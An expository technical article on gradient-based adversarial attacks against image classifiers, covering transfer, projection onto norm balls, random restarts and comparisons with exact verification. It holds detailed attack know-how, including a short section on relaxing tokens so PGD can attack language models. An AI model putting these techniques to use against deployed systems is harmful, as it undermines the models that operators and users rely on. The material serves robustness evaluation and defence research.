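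This fits the two conflicting results fairly well. BIM at ε = 16 took 20 steps of size 1, only a quarter more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the budget. A colour value that moved the wrong way in just three of those steps could end no further than 14 from its original value. Mądry and colleagues' usual attack takes seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so its total movement is 75% more than the minimum. If they also used this step size for transfer, their attack had far more room to change direction and still reach the edge. The two experiments also differed in data, networks and budget, so they can't settle the matter by themselves. Zhang and colleagues' test is stronger evidence because it changed the number of steps while keeping the networks, images and budget the same.

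Similarity between source and target also matters. Mądry and colleagues deliberately used networks from one family, which they considered the likely worst case for transfer. Similarity alone can't explain the disagreement, because Kurakin and colleagues' two copies of Inception v3 were just as closely related. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) provides further evidence that similarity matters. When examples were computed on Inception v3, large steps transferred better to undefended networks and small steps transferred better to defended ones. The paper attributes this to the loss surfaces of undefended networks being more like the source's, though this is a conjecture.

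Even PGD examples transfer poorly from a normally trained network to an adversarially trained one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained wide network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell only to 85.8% on FGSM examples made with a normally trained simple network and to 86.4% on PGD examples made with the same network, so PGD's extra steps gave no advantage here.

### Interactions between pixels

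Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, give a more theoretical reason why multi-step examples might transfer badly. They measure the interaction between two pixel changes, which is how much more the two achieve together than separately. They average this over the presence and absence of all the other changes, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

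With only two inputs, there are no other inputs to average over, so the interaction is the gain from both changes together minus the sum of their separate gains. In the example above, the FGSM perturbation (1, 1) gains 1 from δ₁ alone, 0.5 from δ₂ alone and −0.5 from both, so its interaction is −2. The PGD perturbation (1, −1) gains 1 from δ₁ alone, −0.5 from δ₂ alone and 2.5 from both, so its interaction is +2. PGD's change to the second input helps the attack only in combination with the first, while FGSM's two changes each help alone but hurt the attack together.

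Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, multi-step perturbations have interactions at least as large as those of one-step perturbations. The proof covers steps along the gradient itself, not its sign, and only roughly balances the sizes of the two perturbations. They also computed perturbations of equal Euclidean length on four ImageNet networks and tested them on networks of a different design. Perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well. They argue that two known methods improve transfer by reducing interactions. One averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and the other adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step.

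The theory is plausible, because a combination of changes that raises the loss on one network may do nothing on another, but it does not establish that FGSM transfers better overall. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments for that claim, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that too few steps may have handicapped the iterated attack in such comparisons. A follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), requires the two attacks to have similar strength in any comparison. Kurakin and colleagues' comparison does not meet this condition, since BIM was clearly stronger on the source network.

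### Printing and photographing the examples

Photographing adversarial images is another way to test how closely an attack fits its target, because it changes the exact pixel values but not the network. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to the Inception v3 network that they had attacked. They used 102 images for each setting. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after printing and photographing.

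For randomly chosen images at ε = 16, the camera destroyed 12.5% of the FGSM examples and 40.4% of the BIM examples. This made FGSM the stronger attack on the photographs, where the network's accuracy was 36.4% under FGSM and 49.0% under BIM. BIM had been stronger on the digital images, where accuracy was 28.4% under BIM and 36.3% under FGSM.

The researchers then selected only images for which the digital attack had succeeded with a confidence of at least 80%. This lowered the destruction rate for FGSM to 5.1%, as one would expect, but raised it for BIM to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues inferred that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that are lost when the image is photographed. With about a hundred images per setting, the exact rates are uncertain, but BIM had a higher destruction rate than FGSM at all four budgets they tried,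 with and without the selection.

In a test of simulated changes to 1,000 images, altering the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM adversarial examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from iterative methods. Blurring mixes neighbouring pixels, so it can erase a fine pattern that a change in brightness would leave intact.

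Kurakin and colleagues did not compare perturbations of equal size in these experiments, a weakness the transfer tests share. BIM again took only 20 steps at ε = 16, and the researchers observed that iterative methods produce finer perturbations, which don't always reach the edge of the box. A smaller perturbation is easier to blur away whether or not it fits the network too closely.

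## Projection under different limits on the perturbation

Twenty steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale can move a colour value 40 levels from its original value, five times a limit of 8. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to keep the perturbation within a limit ε. One is to set the step size α to ε/T, so that T steps can't exceed the limit. The other is to take longer steps and project the result back within the limit after each one.

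With α = ε/T, a colour value that ever moves the wrong way ends up inside the box. With longer steps and no projection, the attacker would have to stop after ε/α steps, which is only four steps when ε = 8 and α = 2. In the two-input example above, the attack would have stopped after five steps with a loss of 1.3, whereas clipping let it continue along the edge of the box to the maximum of 2.5.

Mądry and colleagues chose settings in which the steps add up to more than the budget. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01, for a total of 0.4, with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it takes eight of their steps to move a colour value across the range the budget allows, so the seven-step attack can't cross the full range, but the twenty-step attack can cross it twice.

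### The steepest step for each norm

Every limit on the perturbation needs its own projection, and usually its own step as well. The attacker takes the step v of length at most α that maximises the predicted gain g·v, so the best step depends on the norm used to measure length. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, call this method projected steepest descent and note that the step usually uses the same norm as the budget. They add that the raw gradient near a clean image is typically too small for efficient progress. A steepest step avoids this problem because it has length α however small the gradient is.

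Under the ℓ∞ norm, the argument for FGSM applies with α in place of ε, so the step is α·sign(g).

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The predicted gain is g·v = ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient g and the step v. The gain is largest when φ is zero and the step has its full length α, which gives v = αg/‖g‖₂.

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Here

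g·v ≤ |g₁||v₁| + … + |gₙ||vₙ| ≤ maxᵢ|gᵢ| · ‖v‖₁ ≤ α·maxᵢ|gᵢ|,

with equality if the attacker spends all of α on the entry with the largest gradient. The steepest ℓ1 step therefore changes a single colour value.

The table applies the three rules to the gradient from the FGSM example, g = (0.5, −0.01, 0.2), with α = 0.1.

| Norm | Steepest step | Predicted gain | Step in the example | Gain in the example |
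|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | α·sign(g) | α‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.071 |
| ℓ2 | αg/‖g‖₂ | α‖g‖₂ | (0.093, −0.002, 0.037) | 0.054 |
| ℓ1 | α·sign(gⱼ) on the entry j with the largest gradient, 0 elsewhere | α·maxᵢ\|gᵢ\| | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.050 |

The gains can't be used to rank the norms, because a length of 0.1 allows much more change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1. Each norm therefore needs its own budget. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 as the standard values, and use 12 for ℓ1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 shifts each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, and an ℓ1 budget of 12 shifts each by about one level. The same ℓ1 budget could instead change twelve values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

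Under an ℓ1 limit, the steepest step changes only one colour value, so 100 steps can alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found PGD inefficient under ℓ1 for this reason and designed a variant called SLIDE (sparse ℓ1 descent). SLIDE selects the entries whose gradients are largest in absolute value, such as the top 1% (about 31 values per step), and moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. The predicted increase in loss is smaller than for the steepest step, but the prediction is accurate only near the current image, and the perturbation spreads to many values in far fewer steps.

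### Projecting onto each set

Projection finds the allowed point nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the limit. For an ℓ∞ limit, this is the clipping described earlier, because squared distance is a sum over entries and the limit applies to each entry separately.

For ℓ2, the projection leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε, and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. No allowed point is closer to δ than the rescaled one, which lies ‖δ‖₂ − ε away, because the triangle inequality puts every point of length at most ε at least that far from δ.

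Suppose the perturbation has an ℓ2 limit of ε = 1 and is currently (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and is therefore on the boundary. If the gradient there is (2, 0) and α = 0.5, the normalised gradient is (1, 0) and the step leads to (1.1, 0.8), which has length 1.36. Projection divides both entries by 1.36, giving (0.81, 0.59). The second entry therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.59 even though its gradient is zero. Under an ℓ∞ limit it would have stayed at 0.8. Projection also reduces the predicted gain from 1.0 to 0.42.

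If the gradient at (0.6, 0.8) had pointed straight outwards, the step would have led to (0.9, 1.2), and the projection would have returned the point to (0.6, 0.8). The attack stops moving at such a point because no direction along the boundary raises the loss to first order.

The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount λ from the absolute value of every entry and sets to zero any entry smaller than λ:

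zᵢ = sign(δᵢ)·max(|δᵢ| − λ, 0).

Projection onto the ℓ₁ ball is soft-thresholding. If δ is within the budget ε, λ is zero; otherwise λ is set so that the absolute values of the entries of z add up to ε. The formula comes from minimising ½‖z − δ‖₂² + λ(‖z‖₁ − ε) over z. For an entry that stays positive, setting the derivative zᵢ − δᵢ + λ to zero gives zᵢ = δᵢ − λ. An entry of δ with absolute value below λ becomes zero, because keeping any of it would increase the penalty term by more than it would reduce the distance term.

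Suppose ε = 1 and δ = (0.9, −0.5, 0.1), whose absolute values add up to 1.5. Soft-thresholding with λ = 0.2 gives (0.7, −0.3, 0), whose absolute values add up to exactly 1. Rescaling δ as in the ℓ2 case would give (0.6, −0.33, 0.07), which also meets the limit but is farther from δ, at a distance of 0.34 instead of 0.30. Soft-thresholding sets small entries to zero, so ℓ1 attacks tend to leave most of the image unchanged.

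### Keeping the colour values valid

The perturbed image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The allowed set is therefore the overlap of the norm ball and the box of valid pixel values, and the correct projection finds the nearest point in that overlap.

Under ℓ∞ this costs nothing extra. Both limits are intervals for each entry, and together they require

max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ δᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ).

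Clipping to one interval and then the other, in either order, gives the same result as clipping to their overlap. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. They also prove that for an ℓ2 limit, rescaling and clipping in either order always gives a point that satisfies both limits, but not in general the nearest one. The second operation can't undo the first, because both move the perturbation's entries towards zero, and zero satisfies both limits.

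Suppose two colour values are 0.8 and 0.2, the perturbation δ has an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and a step has led to δ = (0.8, 0.6). The first value can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches the maximum of 1.

| Method | Result | Length used | Distance from δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.36 | 0.671 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.16, 0.47) | 0.50 | 0.654 |
| Exact projection | (0.20, 0.46) | 0.50 | 0.617 |

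Rescaling first wastes some of the perturbation budget, because it shrinks the second entry to make room for a change in the first that the pixel range doesn't allow. Liang and colleagues observed that clipping first is a much better approximation in practice, and AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks for measuring robustness, clips first for ℓ2. But Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) rescale first in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*.

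The same waste is worse under ℓ1, because the attack concentrates its changes on a few colour values, which soon reach the ends of the pixel range. In the earlier example, with δ = (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 1, soft-thresholding gives (0.7, −0.3, 0). If the first value can rise by only 0.3, clipping then gives (0.3, −0.3, 0), which uses 0.6 of the budget. Clipping alone gives (0.3, −0.5, 0.1), which is within the budget at 0.9, so the exact projection leaves the other two entries unchanged.

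In general, the exact ℓ1 projection applies the soft threshold and clips each entry to its valid range, with λ chosen so that the perturbation's ℓ1 norm equals the limit after clipping. The 2019 paper *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* derives this form of solution. Croce and Hein derived it independently and showed that sorting the entries is enough to find λ, so the exact projection takes about as long as the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

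### What the approximate projection costs ℓ1 attacks

Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD, including SLIDE, soft-thresholded first and then clipped. Croce and Hein proved that the result never uses more of the ℓ1 budget than the exact projection, and uses strictly less under fairly weak conditions. The attack therefore can't easily reach some perturbations near the edge of the budget that the threat model allows. In a simulation with random images and random steps, the exact projection stayed at the edge while the approximate one landed well inside it, especially when a step changed fewer than 50 values, as in SLIDE, which changes 31.

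Croce and Hein then ran several ℓ1 attacks for 100 steps with each projection, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and two adversarially trained networks. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered the measured robust accuracy in almost all cases. SLIDE and another earlier attack improved slightly. Their own attack improved more; it is an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD (APGD), a variant of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

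With 100 steps and a budget of 12, the new attack reduced robust accuracy by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points more than SLIDE did on eleven of twelve networks. On one ℓ2-trained network, for example, robust accuracy was 32.3% under SLIDE and 27.1% under the new attack. These gaps are not due to the approximate projection alone, since the new attack also adapts its steps and starts with a larger budget that it later shrinks. On the twelfth network, a defence that obscures its gradients, SLIDE did better by 8.1 points.

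The pixel range also affects the steepest ℓ1 step. A single colour value can change by at most 1, so a step of length 12 can't be confined to one entry. The best such step changes the entry with the largest gradient as far as the pixel range allows, then the next largest, until the changes add up to 12. Croce and Hein calculated that this takes about 25 entries on average for an image with uniformly random colour values. Their result gives some support to SLIDE's choice of 31 entries, which Tramèr and Boneh had made for efficiency.

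### Projecting during the attack or only at the end

Enforcing one of the limits only on the finished perturbation is simpler than projecting onto both after every step, but it can make the attack much weaker. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255 on the change to any one colour value. ℓ1-APGD fooled the network on about 92% of the images it had classified correctly when they projected onto both limits after every step, and on 46.7% when they clipped the finished perturbations instead.

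The rates were about 92% and 3.8% for a second attack, FMN, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. FMN's perturbations presumably only just cross the decision boundary, so almost any clipping pulls them back. The final perturbations met the same limits in both cases, but clipping at the end discards part of the change, whereas projection during the run lets later steps put it elsewhere.

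Shirian and colleagues also found that a tighter limit sometimes made the attack more successful. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some adversarial examples. In a similar test on a ResNet-50, the capped attack succeeded more often, by 4 percentage points after one run and 2 after five. The projection affects the attack's path, and a smaller set can be easier to search.

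### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a token by a small amount in the direction of a gradient.

To apply PGD to text, an attacker can write each token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, containing a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The attacker then relaxes the problem by allowing any vector of non-negative weights that add up to 1. These vectors form the probability simplex, whose corners are the real tokens. The model normally turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it can compute with. For a relaxed token, it receives the weighted average of the embeddings. The loss now has a gradient with respect to every weight, so PGD can take steps as before. The threat model has to state which positions in the text the attacker may change,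 instead of a limit on pixel values.

After a step, the weights u may be negative or add up to something other than 1. The projection onto the simplex is

zⱼ = max(uⱼ − τ, 0),

with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. This is soft-thresholding without the signs, except that τ can be negative when the weights add up to too little. For a vocabulary of three tokens and u = (0.8, 0.5, −0.1), τ is 0.15 and the projection is (0.65, 0.35, 0). Adding the same number to every entry of u changes τ by that number and leaves the result as it was, so only differences between the gradient entries matter.

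The result is still a mixture of two tokens, which isn't valid text. The attacker must round it to a single token, such as the one with the largest weight, and this can undo what the optimisation gained. Suppose a position mixes two tokens with weights p and 1 − p, and the loss is 1 + 8p(1 − p). PGD climbs to the even mixture, where the loss is 3. Either token alone gives a loss of 1, so rounding removes the entire gain. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because the maximum of the relaxed problem is itself a mixture. If the loss were linear in the weights, some single token would always reach the maximum, so the damage from rounding depends on how strongly the loss curves between tokens.

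This error is smaller in image attacks. Saving an image with 256 levels per colour value moves each value by at most half a level, which is small compared with a budget of eight levels. In a text attack, rounding (0.65, 0.35, 0) to (1, 0, 0) moves about a third of the weight. Rounding many positions together adds more error, because each mixture was optimised while the others were still mixtures. A text attack therefore has to recompute the loss on the rounded tokens, since the relaxed loss can greatly overestimate the attack's success.

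## Random starts and how close the attack comes to the worst case

Where PGD finishes can depend on where it starts. Take the two-input example again, with L = δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂ and ε = 1. From the clean input, the attack reached the maximum of 2.5. From (−0.5, 0.8), with the same step size of 0.2, it goes to the opposite corner:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
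| Start | – | (−0.5, 0.8) | 0.70 |
| 1 | (−0.6, 1.5) | (−0.7, 1) | 1.20 |
| 2 | (−1, 1.9) | (−0.9, 1) | 1.40 |
| 3 | (−1, 2.3) | (−1, 1) | 1.50 |

At (−1, 1) the gradient is (−1, 2.5), so the next step lowers δ₁ and raises δ₂. Both are already at their limits, so clipping undoes the step. The attack stays at a loss of 1.5 however long it runs, and shorter steps lead to the same corner.

A maximum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which an attack ends at that maximum. In this example, the attack raises δ₁ wherever δ₂ is below 0.5, and raises δ₂ wherever δ₁ is below 0.25. With very short steps, it reaches (1, −1) from 62% of the box and (−1, 1) from the other 38%. BIM always starts at the clean input, which is in the better basin here. With a different loss, the clean input might be in a worse basin, and running BIM again would give the same result.

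### Random starts and restarts

PGD usually starts at x + δ₀, where the attacker draws each entry of δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε and clips the result to the valid pixel range. A restart runs the attack again on the same input from a new random point. An input counts as broken if any run makes the model misclassify it. Suppose one run breaks the first and second of four images, and another breaks the second and third. Accuracy is 50% under each run alone, so averaging the runs would also give 50%, but together they break three images and reduce accuracy to 25%.

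Let p be the share of the box from which a run ends in success. The probability that R independent runs all fail is

(1 − p)^R.

If only the corner with loss 2.5 fools the model in the example above, p is 0.62, so one run fails 38% of the time and five runs all fail 0.8% of the time. If p is 0.01, twenty runs all fail 82% of the time. When p is small, the attacker needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of success, which is about 300 runs when p is 0.01. By the same rule, if 100,000 runs all fail, p is probably below 3 in 100,000, but it may not be zero.

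R runs of T steps take up to RT gradients per image, since the attacker can stop once a run succeeds. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because restarts explore more of the input space. Restarts can't help if the gradients are uninformative everywhere, since every run then fails for the same reason.

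### The landscape study

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to map the local maxima around individual images, for both normally trained and adversarially trained networks. They took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box around each image until the loss stopped rising.

The runs ended at many different maxima, which lay about as far apart as random points in the box. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, two random points are typically about 1.4 apart in Euclidean distance, and opposite corners are 3.5 apart. The angles between the maxima were close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point.

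The final losses for each image, however, were very similar, forming a narrow distribution without extreme outliers. In the runs that Mądry and colleagues plotted step by step, the loss rose in much the same way from every start and soon levelled off. They compared this to the common belief that the training loss, as a function of a network's parameters, has many local minima of nearly equal value.

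From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attack uses only first derivatives. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD also resists every other attack of this kind. They compared this restriction on the attacker to one in cryptography, where security proofs often cover only attackers with limited computation.

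Even if the conjecture is true, PGD could miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their runs can't rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, and argued only that such maxima would be hard to find with first-order methods. By the rule above, 100,000 runs would probably miss a maximum whose basin fills less than about one part in 100,000 of the box. Because the box has 3,072 dimensions, a region that small can still be fairly wide in each direction. For example, a box with sides 99% as long has only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume.

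Mądry and colleagues also cited the range of attacks that their adversarially trained networks withstood. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start, accuracy was 93.2% under PGD, 92.7% under a targeted version and 94.0% under an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss function. This is weaker support than it seems because the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss also used PGD, so the comparison tests the choice of loss more than the search method.

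### What restarts did to a robust MNIST network

If different random starts lead to such similar final losses, restarts should add little to the attack. Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained MNIST network (ε = 0.3) was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits.

| Attack | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
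| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Running the 40-step attack 20 times instead of once caused the network to misclassify another 2.8% of the digits. For these digits, whether the attack worked depended on the starting point. The full attack, 20 runs of 100 steps, raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%.

Some of this may come from runs that ended too early. Forty steps move a pixel by at most 0.4, but a pixel that starts at −0.3 has to move by 0.6 to reach the other side of the box. In the landscape study, each run continued until the loss stopped rising. However, 100 steps are enough for a pixel to cross the box, assuming the same step size, and 20 runs of that length still lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

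The table and the landscape study are compatible, because a small difference in loss can change the model's answer. With ten classes, the answer can flip anywhere between a loss of 0.69 and 2.30. The horizontal axis of the study's MNIST histograms runs to 160, so a spread of one or two units would look like a narrow spike. Ten images may also include none of the few per cent for which the starting point matters. The concentration of losses is therefore a poor reason to skip restarts when measuring accuracy.

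Further computation brought sharply diminishing returns. Mądry's group released its robust networks for a public attack challenge, and Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, cite a tuned PGD attack that left the MNIST network with 88.21% accuracy after 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps. That attack used 900 times as many gradients as the one in the last row of the table and lowered accuracy by about one more percentage point. More runs or steps seem unlikely to lower it much further, which fits the conjecture, but this result doesn't show how many adversarial examples PGD can't reach at all.

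### Comparing PGD with exact answers

Complete verification can settle this for small networks. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example in the box or proves that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed the question as linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

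The box and the network's linear layers are already linear constraints, so only the ReLUs need work. Suppose a ReLU has input z, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output y = max(z, 0). Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0. If a = 1, the first and fourth force y to equal z. A solver looks for an input in the box at which some wrong class has a higher score than the correct one. With k such variables, there are 2^k combinations, and the number the solver has to examine grows exponentially with k in the worst case. In practice, it can often rule out most of them. Many ReLUs also stay on, or stay off, over the whole box and need no variable. In one network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image needed one at ε = 0.1.

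That network was a small convolutional one with two convolutional layers. Its training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which made it easier to verify. For versions of it trained at four different budgets on MNIST, the verifier settled every test image:

| ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
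| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and excludes images that the network misclassified without any attack, since those need no search. At ε = 0.4, PGD estimated robust accuracy at 60.8%, but the exact value was 51.0%. At ε = 0.1, the estimate was off by only about a quarter of a percentage point, though PGD still missed one vulnerable image in nine. On a network trained with PGD examples, also at ε = 0.1, PGD found an error rate of 9.03%, compared with the exact 9.74%, so it missed about one vulnerable image in eight.

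Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD missed. For each vulnerable digit, they computed the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, then ran PGD from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when this size was well below ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the size approached ε. They had expected a decline, because an image whose nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the box probably has fewer of them inside it, and a smaller region of starting points from which PGD reaches them. Restarts should recover some of the missed images, but how many depends on the size of this region.

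*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, by Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), measured the shortfall as a distance. They studied an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and an adversarially trained copy of it. For ten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest perturbation, then used a verifier to find the true minimum. Like PGD, this attack follows gradients and can get stuck.

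Under the ℓ∞ norm, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's result on both networks, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. The verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, so the average for the ordinary network covers less than half of its cases. Carlini and colleagues took the result as support for the idea that first-order attacks are universal. They also found that taking random steps before the descent did not help much, but a small step towards the known minimum was enough for the attack to reach it. This suggests that random starts seldom landed in the basins that lead to the true minimum.

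At a fixed budget, an error of 12% in distance can change whether an image counts as robust. Suppose the nearest adversarial example to an image lies at 0.28, and the attack finds nothing closer than 0.31. The image wrongly counts as robust at ε = 0.3, but not at ε = 0.4, because both distances are within that budget. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that the adversarial examples PGD misses cluster just inside the budget.

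### Larger networks

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the computation needed for complete verification, which gives exact answers, grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. For larger networks, researchers therefore tend to report a range for robust accuracy, from the share of images that a verifier proves robust to the share that survives an attack.

On a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues narrowed the range for the true worst-case error to about a third of a percentage point. At ε = 8/255, the network's error was 72.93% without an attack and 76.52% under PGD, and the true worst-case error was between 77.29% and 77.60%. PGD overestimated the network's worst-case accuracy by only about one point, but it missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images among those the network classified correctly without an attack. The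 accuracy gap looks small because the network classified so few images correctly even without an attack.

More recent work applies the same method to more accurate networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, reports both accuracy under AutoAttack and verified accuracy for seven-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some of the images in the gap between these two numbers may be robust, but the verifier ran out of time to prove it, so the gap doesn't directly measure what the attack missed.

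A verifier can also show that a network is more robust than one tested only with attacks. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of 93.82% at ε = 0.3. Its training used interval bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for every unit over the whole box. Mądry's released network has a robust accuracy of at most 88.21% at the same budget, because it misclassified the rest of the images under the tuned PGD attack.

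These comparisons mostly concern networks that researchers trained to be easy to verify, and PGD may do better or worse on others. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the small convolutional network on PGD examples instead, each image took about 136 seconds to verify at ε = 0.1, up from 3.5 seconds. They could only narrow the worst-case error to between 4.21% and 7.21%, while PGD had found an error of 4.10%.

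### Hidden adversarial examples

Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the edge of the budget, where PGD is weak. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) later used a different method to build networks whose adversarial examples are hard for attacks to find. Their purpose was to catch verifiers that claim false proofs.

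For each chosen input, they picked a random point in the box and trained the network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to keep the network correct on the perturbations that attacks found. These two aims conflict, and training struggled until they used perturbations from several recent rounds at once. They then discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 hidden examples in 26 networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used a benchmark of this kind, in which every input has an adversarial example, so any claimed proof of robustness points to a bug. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

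The hidden examples show that the kind of maxima Mądry and colleagues could not rule out exist, at least in networks built to contain them. However, these maxima don't seem to be very high. Zhou and colleagues limited how far the wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's at a hidden example, because a large gap made the example easier for attacks to find. High peaks in the loss may usually have slopes wide enough for gradient-based attacks to find.

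Their tests exposed real bugs in three leading verifiers, so a published proof of robustness can be wrong too.

### Choosing better starting points

Ordinary adversarially trained networks also have some images that PGD cannot break with any practical number of uniform random starts. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the landscape study on two images that PGD had failed to break. PGD failed again from all 100,000 random starts, with final losses concentrated between 0 and 1, much as Mądry and colleagues would have predicted. But when Wang and colleagues first moved each starting point to a more promising part of the box, PGD succeeded from more than half of them.

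They found these parts of the box by computing guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around the current point. The bounds are two parallel linear functions, such as 2x and 2x + 3 for a single input x. Their shared slope (here 2) describes the whole region instead of a single point. The attack follows this slope for some steps, then switches to ordinary PGD.

Wang and colleagues concluded that PGD is not the ultimate first-order attack. Whether they refuted the conjecture depends partly on how "first-order" is defined, because computing the bounds requires the network's weights and not only gradients of the loss. But the final stage of their attack is PGD itself, so PGD could have reached good maxima from suitable starting points, which uniform sampling failed to find. Wang and colleagues chose the two images because PGD failed on them, so the images show that such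 cases exist but not how common they are.

With equal running time on 1,024 MNIST digits, their attack succeeded on 56.2% of the digits for one adversarially trained network and 44.4% for another, while PGD succeeded on 39.2% and 34.4%. On Mądry's released network, their attack succeeded on 11.6% and PGD on 7.2%. The tuned PGD attack with 1,800 restarts had about the same success rate as theirs on that network, so the bounds mainly saved computation there.

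Tashiro and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs less computation, called output-diversified initialisation. Uniform random starts are far apart in pixel space but produce similar outputs, because random pixel changes mostly cancel in the network's weighted sums. The new method spreads the starts out in the network's output instead. Before each run, the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, takes two sign steps, with projection, to raise the weighted sum of the class scores, and starts PGD from there. One run might begin where the score for "ship" is relatively high, and another where the score for "frog" is.

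On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the outputs at two starting points were on average 6.41 apart with this method and 0.38 apart with uniform starts. The final losses in the landscape study may therefore have been close together partly because the network probably produced nearly the same output at every starting point.

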